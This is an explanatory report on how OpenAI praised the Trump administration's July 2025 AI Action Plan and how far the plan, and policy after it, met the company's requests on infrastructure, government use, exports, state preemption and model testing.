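# OpenAI's endorsement of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan

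## What did OpenAI say about the AI Action Plan?

The Trump White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists what federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, above all China, in artificial intelligence. OpenAI publicly praised the plan several times between July and October 2025. Most of the praise was general. The specific praise concerned the government's own use of AI and the training of workers, and OpenAI had business in both areas.

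### Origin and status of the plan

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed an executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", that gave officials 180 days to produce the plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation then issued a request for information, a formal call for public comments before officials write a policy. It drew more than 10,000 responses, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The finished plan carries the names of OSTP director Michael Kratsios, White House AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

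OpenAI was one of the respondents. Its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent OSTP a 15-page letter on 13 March, four months before the plan appeared. OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter on its website under five headings: regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government adoption of AI.

The plan has three parts, called pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest, with 15 subsections on matters such as deregulation, freely downloadable models, workers, and the use of AI in industry and government. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, on matters including permits for data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, on selling American AI abroad, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and testing the most capable models for national security risks. Good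 Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation* (2025) counts over 90 recommended federal actions.

The Action Plan's recommendations do not bind anyone by themselves. The plan's introduction, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted with comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), gives its objective as "to articulate policy recommendations". McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, likewise refers to "nonbinding policy goals".

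Three executive orders that Trump signed the same day do have force within the government and put parts of the plan into effect. One speeds up federal permits for data centers. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting American AI technology. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns what the administration regards as ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy. The rest of the plan was still a set of intentions when companies praised it in July 2025.

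### Lehane's post and the White House list

OpenAI's earliest known reaction is a July 2025 LinkedIn post in which Lehane said the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere." The quote comes from a press article excerpted on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. The journalist, who calls Lehane OpenAI's "chief policy officer", read the post as a sign that the company was pleased, and added that OpenAI had not returned a request for comment on the plan. The quote shows public approval from the company's most senior policy executive, but it is limited evidence because it is only eight words long, mentions no specific provision, and may leave out other things Lehane wrote in the post.

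Such enthusiasm was common that week. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) describes "glowing reactions" from the technology industry as a whole. On 24 July, the White House gathered more than fifty endorsements in a press release, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. They came from AI developers, including Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Amazon, and from organisations in other industries, such as Chevron, the American Beverage association and the National Association of Realtors. The release does not include endorsements from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

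The day after the launch, the White House issued a press release with many endorsements of the plan but none from OpenAI. This does not establish that OpenAI was unenthusiastic about the plan. Two of its largest competitors are also missing, and the press release does not specify whom the staff asked or which statements reached them in time.

Lukewarm praise also seems an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's absence, because the standard for inclusion was low. Amazon's entry refers to "consistent standards" and continued collaboration but never mentions the plan, and Anthropic's includes conditions. Several other entries have the hashtags and tagged accounts of social media posts, so the format of a LinkedIn post would have been acceptable. The most likely explanation is probably that OpenAI had no suitable statement ready or that nobody collected it, but there is no direct evidence for that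 either.

### The one-dollar ChatGPT deal

OpenAI next invoked the plan on 6 August 2025, two weeks after the launch, when it and the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, announced an offer for federal agencies. Each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organizations, for $1 for a year.

OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) sets out the terms of the offer, which was open to the whole executive branch. For an additional 60 days, OpenAI would give unlimited use of its advanced models and features, such as Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports from online sources. The company promised introductory training and a user community for federal employees, with the consulting firms Slalom and Boston Consulting Group helping agencies deploy the product.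 It said it would not train its models on the agencies' data, which was already its rule for business customers. OpenAI cited a pilot in Pennsylvania, where state employees using ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks.

The praise is in the second paragraph of the announcement, where OpenAI wrote that the effort "delivers on a core pillar of the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan". Strictly speaking, this is wrong. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the text held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists government adoption as a subsection of the innovation pillar, not as one of the three pillars.

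The looseness matters little, because the deal matches a specific recommendation in that subsection. The administration recommends requiring every agency to ensure, as far as practicable, that employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models have access to them and training in their use. OpenAI was offering both for a dollar. The administration also wanted GSA to run a "procurement toolbox" that would let agencies choose among several companies' models. A nearly free year of ChatGPT gave OpenAI an early place in that market.

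In GSA's press release, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company was proud to partner with the agency, "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan", to make ChatGPT available across the government. This is Altman's only known statement that names the plan. In it, he describes the partnership as carrying out the plan but gives no opinion on the plan's other contents. Neither he nor any OpenAI spokesperson is known to have assessed the plan as a whole.

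Joseph Larson of OpenAI gave a third version to Fox News the day before the announcement, describing the $1 offer as something "which we believe to be in line with the AI action plan". This wording is more guarded and more accurate than "delivers on a core pillar".

In the same article, Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, said that the agency had read the plan as a call for "widespread adoption". He said OpenAI's team had used the same words in their first call, urging GSA to get the tools to as many federal workers as possible. Gruenbaum did not say when the call took place. His account suggests that both sides took shared language from the plan to discuss a sale that OpenAI wanted. GSA's release also ties the deal to two White House budget office memoranda on federal AI use and to an executive order of 20 March on consolidating procurement.

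However, OpenAI did not always cite the plan when it could have. On 5 August it released a set of open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) and argued in its newsletter that they served American interests. The administration had made much the same argument in the plan two weeks earlier, saying that open models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". *Open Weights and Open Gates* (OpenAI Global Affairs, 2025) called widely adopted models "a form of soft power" but did not mention the plan. The newsletter's policy pages covered the antitrust case against Google instead.

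### The October letter

OpenAI's fullest known statement on the plan is an eleven-page letter that Lehane (2025) wrote to Kratsios at OSTP on 27 October 2025. Lehane made a new set of proposals and mentioned the plan three times.

Lehane first mentioned the plan to praise it, writing that OpenAI "was pleased to see" it "recognize how critical AI is to America's national interests" and that the country's lead depends on "chips, data, talent and energy". Lehane also welcomed a recent step by the Department of Energy and thanked OSTP for consulting people across the field. In the next paragraph, OpenAI asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. By Lehane's figures, China added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States added 51. The praise for the administration's recognition that energy matters therefore serves partly to introduce a request for much more energy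 capacity.

In the second mention, Lehane wrote that "OpenAI supports the workforce policies proposed in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan." This is the only known case of anyone at the company endorsing a whole group of the plan's recommendations outright. For workers in general, the administration proposed to prioritize AI skills in federal education and training funding, let employers reimburse AI training tax-free in some cases, set up a research hub on AI and jobs at the Department of Labor, and pay for rapid retraining of people displaced by AI. For the construction of data centers and power supply, it proposed apprenticeships and industry-led courses for electricians, ventilation technicians and workers in similar trades.

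Lehane was open about why the skilled trades mattered to OpenAI. According to an analysis the company commissioned, its building plans for the next five years would require an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to support federal funding for training. It also had new services to promote, including a certification program meant to improve the AI skills of 10 million Americans by 2030 and a jobs platform due to start in 2026.

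In the last and most detailed mention, Lehane proposed local "AI Hubs" that would connect infrastructure companies with community colleges and trade schools, using "the workforce intermediary strategy endorsed by the AI Action Plan". Workforce intermediaries are organizations that link employers with local training providers. The plan's recommendations about them hardly amount to a strategy. In one, the administration asks states and intermediaries to run pilot programs for retraining, and in another it mentions support for intermediaries as a way to expand apprenticeships.

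Elsewhere in the letter, Lehane did not credit the plan in several places where he could have. He asked for new categorical exclusions, which exempt routine projects from lengthy environmental review, and cited an example from the Department of Energy, although the plan had recommended such exclusions for data centers in July. He also asked for more staff and a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, without mentioning that the plan assigns it a long list of tasks. The letter praises the administration by name for a tax credit for chip factories and for faster security approval of software that agencies use. OpenAI was asking for more of the same, so these omissions are not signs of disagreement. They do show that by October the plan was one of many references for the company, and that a search for the words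 "Action Plan" would understate how much of the administration's program OpenAI liked.

### What the praise covered

OpenAI's specific praise concerns three of the plan's thirty subsections, the one on AI adoption in government and the two on workers. In its remark about chips, data, talent and energy, the company alluded to several others but did not endorse any particular measure. In these statements, it did not comment on the plan's proposal to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, its export packages, its call for tighter enforcement of chip export controls, or its measures against the misuse of AI in biology.

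OpenAI's most conspicuous omission was the plan's position on political bias. The administration recommended that the government contract only with developers of language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and one of the three executive orders addressed the same issue. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) called this part of the plan a "time bomb" for technology companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that liked much of the plan, complained to Axios that politics was "infecting the discussion" of technical matters. The requirement applied directly to OpenAI, which was about to offer a language model to every federal agency, but its August announcement does not mention it. Since a company has reason to avoid criticizing a customer in a sales announcement, its absence does not show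 whether OpenAI accepted the condition or kept its objections private.

Anthropic, OpenAI's close competitor and the maker of the Claude models, also endorsed the plan, but in different terms. In the statement the White House reproduced, Anthropic said it was "encouraged" by the plan's focus on infrastructure and federal adoption, and by its steps on safety testing and security coordination. It said many of the recommendations reflected its own response to OSTP's request for information, a claim OpenAI did not make for itself in any of the statements above. Anthropic also looked forward to working with the administration "while ensuring appropriate attention to catastrophic risks and maintaining strong export controls." These conditions were mild enough for the White House to include in a list of praise for the plan, but they suggest where Anthropic expected problems.

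OpenAI attached no such conditions, perhaps partly because of where its remarks appeared. Anthropic published a considered response to the plan, whereas OpenAI commented in a social media post, publicity for a government contract, and a letter asking the recipient for favors, where people seldom voice reservations. OpenAI's unqualified tone is therefore weaker evidence of full agreement than it looks. Anthropic's example shows only that a leading AI company could state a reservation in public and still have the White House quote it with approval.

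## Did the plan match OpenAI's requests on infrastructure, government use and exports?

The Action Plan resembles OpenAI's proposals more in its aims than in its measures. The table below lists 21 requests on infrastructure, workers, government use and exports from the company's March letter to OSTP (Lehane, 2025). The administration recommended five in much the same form, pursued the aims of eleven by other means, and left out five. The omissions include money for data centers, faster security approval for software that agencies buy, and a three-tier system for chip exports.

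The comparison uses the White House's text of the plan. "Matched" means the plan contains the same measure, even in a narrower form. "Partly matched" means the administration pursued the same aim by other means. "Absent" means the plan contains neither the measure nor another means to the same aim. The totals depend on how one splits the requests, so they are only a rough guide.

| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Verdict |
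|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure** | | |
| Categorical exclusions from federal environmental review | New exclusions for data center-related actions | Matched |
| AI Economic Zones with faster permits and tax incentives | Faster permits nationwide and federal land, but no zones or tax incentives | Partly matched |
| National Transmission Highway Act | Upgrades to existing power lines and faster connection of power plants, but no new law | Partly matched |
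| Purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans for data centers | None | Absent |
| Priority orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act | None | Absent |
| Digitized government records | Secure access to restricted federal data | Partly matched |
| A requirement that AI companies give computing power to public universities | Partnerships with companies to supply researchers | Partly matched |
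| A "Compact for AI" with allies on capital and supply chains | An alliance centered on shared export controls | Partly matched |
| **Workers** | | |
| Training pipelines for electricians and similar trades | Employer-designed training and apprenticeships in the same trades | Matched |
| Wider use of tax-favored education savings accounts | Tax-free reimbursement of AI training by employers | Partly matched |
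| **Government use** | | |
| Faster security approval, with temporary waivers for testing | None | Absent |
| Quicker purchasing routes | A procurement toolbox | Partly matched |
| Custom models and computing power for national security | Classified computing and standards for secure data centers | Partly matched |
| Faster facility clearances for AI companies | None | Absent |
| **Exports** | | |
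| Three tiers of countries, with more in the top tier | None | Absent |
| No country caps on computing power | No caps, because the administration had already dropped the rule that set them | Partly matched |
| Commercial diplomacy to sell American AI | Full-stack export packages | Partly matched |
| Global bans on Huawei chips | Exclusion of adversaries' technology from American AI infrastructure | Partly matched |
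| Strict controls on China, possibly extending to chipmaking components | Tighter enforcement and new controls on chipmaking subsystems | Matched |
| Security mechanisms built into chips | Use of location verification in chips | Matched |
| Support for American companies in international standards bodies | Advocacy in those bodies for rules that promote innovation | Matched |

### Environmental review

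The plan most clearly matches OpenAI's infrastructure requests on environmental review, although the details differ. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study environmental effects before it approves or funds a project or lets someone build on its land. If significant effects are likely, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which can take years. If the agency is unsure, it usually starts with a shorter environmental assessment.

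Under a categorical exclusion, the agency does not have to prepare either document. It decides in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant environmental effect. When a company proposes a project in that class, officials check only that the project fits and that nothing unusual, such as an endangered species on the site, calls for a fuller study. The exclusion covers only NEPA, so a developer may still need an air permit to burn gas on site or a Clean Water Act permit to fill a wetland. An exclusion changes nothing for a data center on private land that needs no federal approval or money, since NEPA does not apply there.

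Lehane suggested exclusions as one possible feature of AI Economic Zones, in which local, state and federal governments would work with industry to speed up permits for "new solar arrays, wind farms, and nuclear reactors". OpenAI's request centered on power plants, but the administration recommended exclusions for data center-related actions and told agencies to adopt one another's existing exclusions where possible. For the power supply, it proposed wider use of FAST-41, a process that puts a large project's federal permits on a common timetable.

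Lehane also gave a "national security waiver" as an example of an exclusion, but a waiver would let a project skip the review because the country needs it, whatever the harm. An exclusion depends on a finding that projects of a certain kind do little harm. The administration recommended only the exclusion, and limited it to actions that normally have no significant effect, so a very large campus with its own gas plant might not qualify. By October 2025 Lehane had separated the two ideas, asking for exclusions where construction would do little damage and for "alternative arrangements" under NEPA on national security grounds.

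Some permitting changes had gone ahead by then. Lehane noted that the Department of Energy had added an exclusion for very small nuclear reactors on federal sites, and that the government had announced plans to revise the clean-air rules on when construction may begin. The department had also asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to write standard rules for connecting data centers and other large users to the grid. OpenAI welcomed these steps but still wanted new exclusions, which suggests that the July recommendation had not yet met the company's needs.

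### Money, power lines and equipment

OpenAI's requests for financial support fared worst. Lehane supported a sovereign wealth fund, government commitments to buy computing power, and tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure. The March submission calls these "solutions already proposed by this Administration", so their absence from the plan is somewhat surprising. The closest recommendation is that the Defense Department secure agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which would reserve capacity without committing the government to buy any. The administration wanted agencies such as the Export-Import Bank to help with AI deals, but only for sales abroad.

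One reason may be that the plan listed actions the executive branch could take, while new tax credits and the National Transmission Highway Act would need Congress to pass them. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the government already had loan programs and powers under the Defense Production Act.

Title I of that act lets the government require a manufacturer to fill one order before others. Lehane wanted the government to prioritize orders for the gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear that data centers need. In the plan, the administration mentioned only Title III, which deals with funding for production, and listed it among several ways to invest in new manufacturing technologies.

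OpenAI and the administration both wanted a bigger power grid. Lehane wanted a law as ambitious as the 1956 highway act to speed up planning, permits and payment for transmission lines, fiber and gas pipelines. New power lines can take ten years or more, partly because the parties must agree on whose customers will pay. The administration's recommendations begin with the existing grid. They call for keeping power plants from closing early, drawing on backup generators at peak times, and upgrading lines to carry more electricity along existing routes, but they do not settle who pays for new lines. The administration also gave priority to "dispatchable" power, from plants that operators can turn on when needed, and named geothermal and nuclear energy as new sources to embrace. Solar and wind, which OpenAI had listed, are not dispatchable without storage.

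OpenAI soon repeated many of the requests that the plan had left out. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), its infrastructure blueprint from September, again calls for Defense Production Act priority, this time including batteries and specialty steel. It also proposes federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

In October Lehane added the target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, a figure with no counterpart in the plan. To reach it, Lehane proposed to:

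- extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centers, AI servers and grid components such as transformers
- offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers
- create a national reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials
- give federal regulators more power to overcome state-level barriers to transmission lines
- let data centers connect before grid upgrades are complete if they can cut their use when power runs short.

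As an example of the delays, Lehane cited a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete. The requests show that the missing items still mattered to OpenAI three months after it praised the plan.

### Data and training

Lehane wanted agencies to digitize records that exist only in analog form, and cited the National Archives, which uses software to make scanned text searchable. Developers using the data could then help governments design better policies. The administration focused instead on data that is sensitive or of uneven quality. It recommended secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, an online portal for controlled access, and minimum quality standards for scientific data. These measures would probably help approved researchers more than a company looking for large amounts of text to train on.

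The two documents make similar proposals for training in the skilled trades, and both would have employers help design the courses. Lehane proposed a "backbone organization" to find out which workers companies needed and to build training with unions, community colleges and trade associations. The administration recommended supporting similar intermediaries, although its section on infrastructure jobs does not mention unions. The tax measures differ more. OpenAI wanted to expand 529 plans, which are tax-favored savings accounts for education, while the administration's proposal helps workers whose employers pay for AI training.

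In one case OpenAI asked for a stricter rule than the administration recommended. Lehane proposed "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", so that states could build research centers around local industries such as farming. The administration suggested voluntary partnerships with technology companies through an existing pilot program, the National AI Research Resource. A large company like OpenAI could probably have met such a requirement more easily than its smaller rivals, which may help explain why it proposed one.

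### Government use

In March, Lehane called AI adoption in federal agencies "unacceptably low" and put much of the blame on security approval. Cloud software for agencies generally has to pass a review called FedRAMP, which OpenAI said took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial market. Lehane proposed a faster path for products that met certain criteria, which could include US incorporation, an outside security audit, a recent test by hired hackers with every finding addressed, and an in-house AI model in the top 20 of a recognized ranking. The ranking criterion would have favored leading developers, including OpenAI, over firms that build on other companies' models. Lehane also proposed temporary waivers that could let agencies use new services about a year earlier, while the vendor awaited full approval.

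The plan does not mention FedRAMP. Its procurement toolbox would make it easier for agencies to choose among models, and its recommendation that agencies give staff access to advanced models would increase demand. The recommendation went further than OpenAI, which had not asked for a mandate. But neither measure shortens the FedRAMP security review, and agencies required to provide a chatbot would still need one they were allowed to use. The $1 ChatGPT offer two weeks later removed price as an obstacle, but price had not been OpenAI's main complaint.

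The government did speed up the reviews, but outside the plan, so an "absent" verdict does not mean that the administration rejected a request. In October, Lehane praised "FedRAMP 20X", a new process that relies on automated checks instead of long paperwork, and a separate track that gives AI products priority. He also asked for similar changes at the Defense Department (renamed the Department of War by the administration).

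For national security work, OpenAI wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks with no commercial market such as classified nuclear work. It also wanted faster facility clearances, which allow a company to handle classified material and can take a year or longer. The plan recommended more classified computing and new standards for highly secure data centers, but it did not recommend custom models or faster clearances. OpenAI still saw a shortage of classified computing power in October, when Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", a group of data centers for government AI that private investors would help fund.

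### Exports

OpenAI and the administration both wanted most of the world to use American AI and expected China to supply any country that the United States turned away, but they disagreed about how to choose the buyers.

OpenAI's export proposal started from the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have imposed a worldwide, three-tier licensing system on high-end chips and certain AI models, according to the risk-analysis company Kharon. Close allies were in the top tier, China and other adversaries in the bottom one, and most of the world in between. The rule would have limited how many chips companies could send to certain markets without federal approval, according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

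Lehane proposed to keep the tiers but change their membership:

- Tier I would take in any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a relatively low risk of passing chips on to others.
- Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of failing to stop such diversion. They would face tighter security requirements but have a transparent route into Tier I.
- Tier III would contain China and a small group of countries aligned with it, and would have no access.

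Lehane also wanted to remove the country caps on computing power.

The administration had abandoned this framework before it published the plan. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still on the books, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that the government had never enforced the rule.

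The plan does not classify countries in a new way. Its main export proposal is the full-stack package, a bundle of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Groups of companies propose packages, the Commerce Department selects some, and other agencies help arrange deals with foreign buyers. The offer is open to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

Under OpenAI's system, the government would mainly have judged countries. Any American company could have looked up a country's tier and known roughly what it could sell there. With packages, the government also chooses among sellers and supports particular transactions. Officials gain bargaining power because they can ask for something in return each time, but access becomes less predictable for buyers and for companies outside the chosen groups. Officials also no longer have to decide in public whether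 a country's use of AI is democratic enough.

The program took more than a year to produce results. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, which are led by 19 companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The chosen packages get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering the full stack.

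Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June against using the program to approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". The second phase makes that concern more pressing, because support for a single sale may add nothing to what the seller already planned. The department also negotiates directly with governments. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

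The two documents were closer on China. OpenAI wanted to keep the existing chip controls and suggested extending them to components for making advanced chips. The administration recommended new controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines and closer monitoring of where chips end up. It did not go as far as the global bans on Huawei chips that OpenAI proposed. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei chips "risks violating" American export controls, but the plan would bar adversaries' technology only from American AI infrastructure.

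The government later loosened one of the export controls that OpenAI had wanted to keep. In January 2026, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exports must meet strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States.

Elsewhere, policy has moved some way back toward OpenAI's tiers. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. The narrower November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".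 That criterion is close to the test OpenAI proposed for Tier II, although the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements.

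## Did the plan give OpenAI the relief it sought from state laws and copyright claims?

The plan gave OpenAI neither kind of relief. On state laws, the administration adopted the part of OpenAI's proposal that had a federal office test advanced models, but left out the legal protection companies would have received in return. The plan does not mention copyright, although President Trump sided with OpenAI on it in the speech that launched the plan. By December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, and the main copyright suits against OpenAI remained open.

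### The exchange OpenAI proposed

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. A president cannot preempt state law by announcing a policy. A federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given it. Lehane conceded in a footnote to the March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress."

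In the first of its five sets of proposals, OpenAI asked for preemption of state laws in exchange for AI companies' cooperation with the federal government. On a "purely voluntary and optional basis", companies would keep the government informed about their models' risks and capabilities and take part in testing, including on the secure premises of federal agencies. The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" for this, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to study the risks of advanced models. The office would also check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards.

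In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, easier routes to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024, and no state yet had a law of that kind when OpenAI asked for the protection.

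Lehane justified the request by pointing to "781 and counting" AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. In an August post about California, OpenAI (2025) put the number at 1,000. These counts overstate the problem because they cover bills on any AI subject, most state bills never become law, and OpenAI wanted relief only from rules on frontier model security. Lehane also argued that state laws help China because a state can enforce them more easily against an American company than a Chinese one. He is probably right about enforcement, but how much the laws help China depends on the cost of compliance, which he did not estimate.

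The trade was less voluntary than it sounds, because legal protection would have gone to "participating companies" and a developer that stayed out might have remained subject to every state's rules. It was also lopsided, since Lehane did not propose any binding federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The federal office could only have asked companies for the kind of safety plan that a state could have required them to write.

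### What the administration recommended

The Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, a month before the plan appeared. Under the plan, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", focusing on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It would also look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, and would join other agencies in helping American developers guard against hackers and disloyal staff. These tasks are close to the ones OpenAI listed for its front door, and some of the wording is similar.

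The plan omits the other half of the trade, as it contains no liability protection for companies that cooperate and no request for Congress to override state laws. Instead, the administration proposed to pressure states through federal funding. The White House budget office would work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding so that they consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" in their decisions and limit funds where a state's rules may make the money less effective. In the same passage, the administration said Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much. The plan does not define "prudent" or "burdensome".

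For a company, withholding money from states is a poor substitute for preemption. OpenAI would still have to obey the law of a state that lost a grant. The threat works only if legislators value the money more than the law, and those in a large state such as California could decide to keep the law.

The administration also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. In principle, the FCC could then issue regulations that preempt those rules. But the act deals with communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that the act covers state rules on how companies develop AI models.

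The plan offered one kind of legal relief that OpenAI had not requested in March. The administration wanted to review every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under President Biden, to ensure that none advanced theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, so the company stood to gain, though the plan names no companies. The review would not have affected state law.

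The simplest explanation for why the plan left out preemption is that the executive branch could arrange testing by itself but could not grant preemption. Congress had also just refused to grant it. On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the launch, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The moratorium's sponsors had tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. The plan's funding provision uses similar but milder pressure, and it needed no vote.

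At the launch, Trump went further than the plan, calling for "one common sense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to the transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. He argued that otherwise the most restrictive state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. His proposal also went beyond OpenAI's request, which covered only frontier model security, and was hard to reconcile with the plan's promise to respect prudent state laws.

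### State laws after the plan

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had formally committed to work with CAISI to evaluate its models, and recommended that California avoid duplicating the requirements of comparable governments. The company was therefore keeping its side of the March exchange without the promised protection, and asking a state to take that into account. Newsom still signed SB 53 in September, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

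Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*. It also made the plan's funding threat more concrete. The money at stake includes the main federal broadband program, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

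The order did not itself override any state law. A task force can win only if a court finds that a state law already violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The administration needed Congress to override other state laws, and the order provided for a legislative proposal. The proposed federal standard would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

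Federal testing of AI models advanced faster. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order seeking access to new models for up to 30 days before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. Participation was voluntary, and agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on a draft. The testing was much like what OpenAI had offered in March 2025, and the companies again got no protection from state law in exchange.

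OpenAI's own position was changing by then. The day after Trump's order, it released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* show that the company now wanted mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, though "not to approve or block deployments". It still wanted Congress to preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". The new proposal therefore kept the March exchange but made testing compulsory.

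*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman made the same distinction in talks with lawmakers, urging them to fund testing by the Commerce Department and reject a system of approvals before release. On 29 July, again in Washington, he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation but did not commit to mandatory vetting of frontier models, according to PYMNTS.

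Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to treat some state laws as useful. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), its policy chief described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt as a national standard. California, New York and Illinois were the models. Lehane still warned against a patchwork of differing state laws, and against states conducting technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

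Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. A month later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and endorsed four more California bills. The bills cover independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young users, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI models could do.

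Some observers doubted that OpenAI's interests had changed as much as its policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argues that a large laboratory already does everything on Lehane's list, so the burden would fall on smaller rivals. It also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Lehane's post partly answers the first objection by proposing to limit the requirements to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", though whether smaller rivals were spared would depend on where Congress set the threshold.

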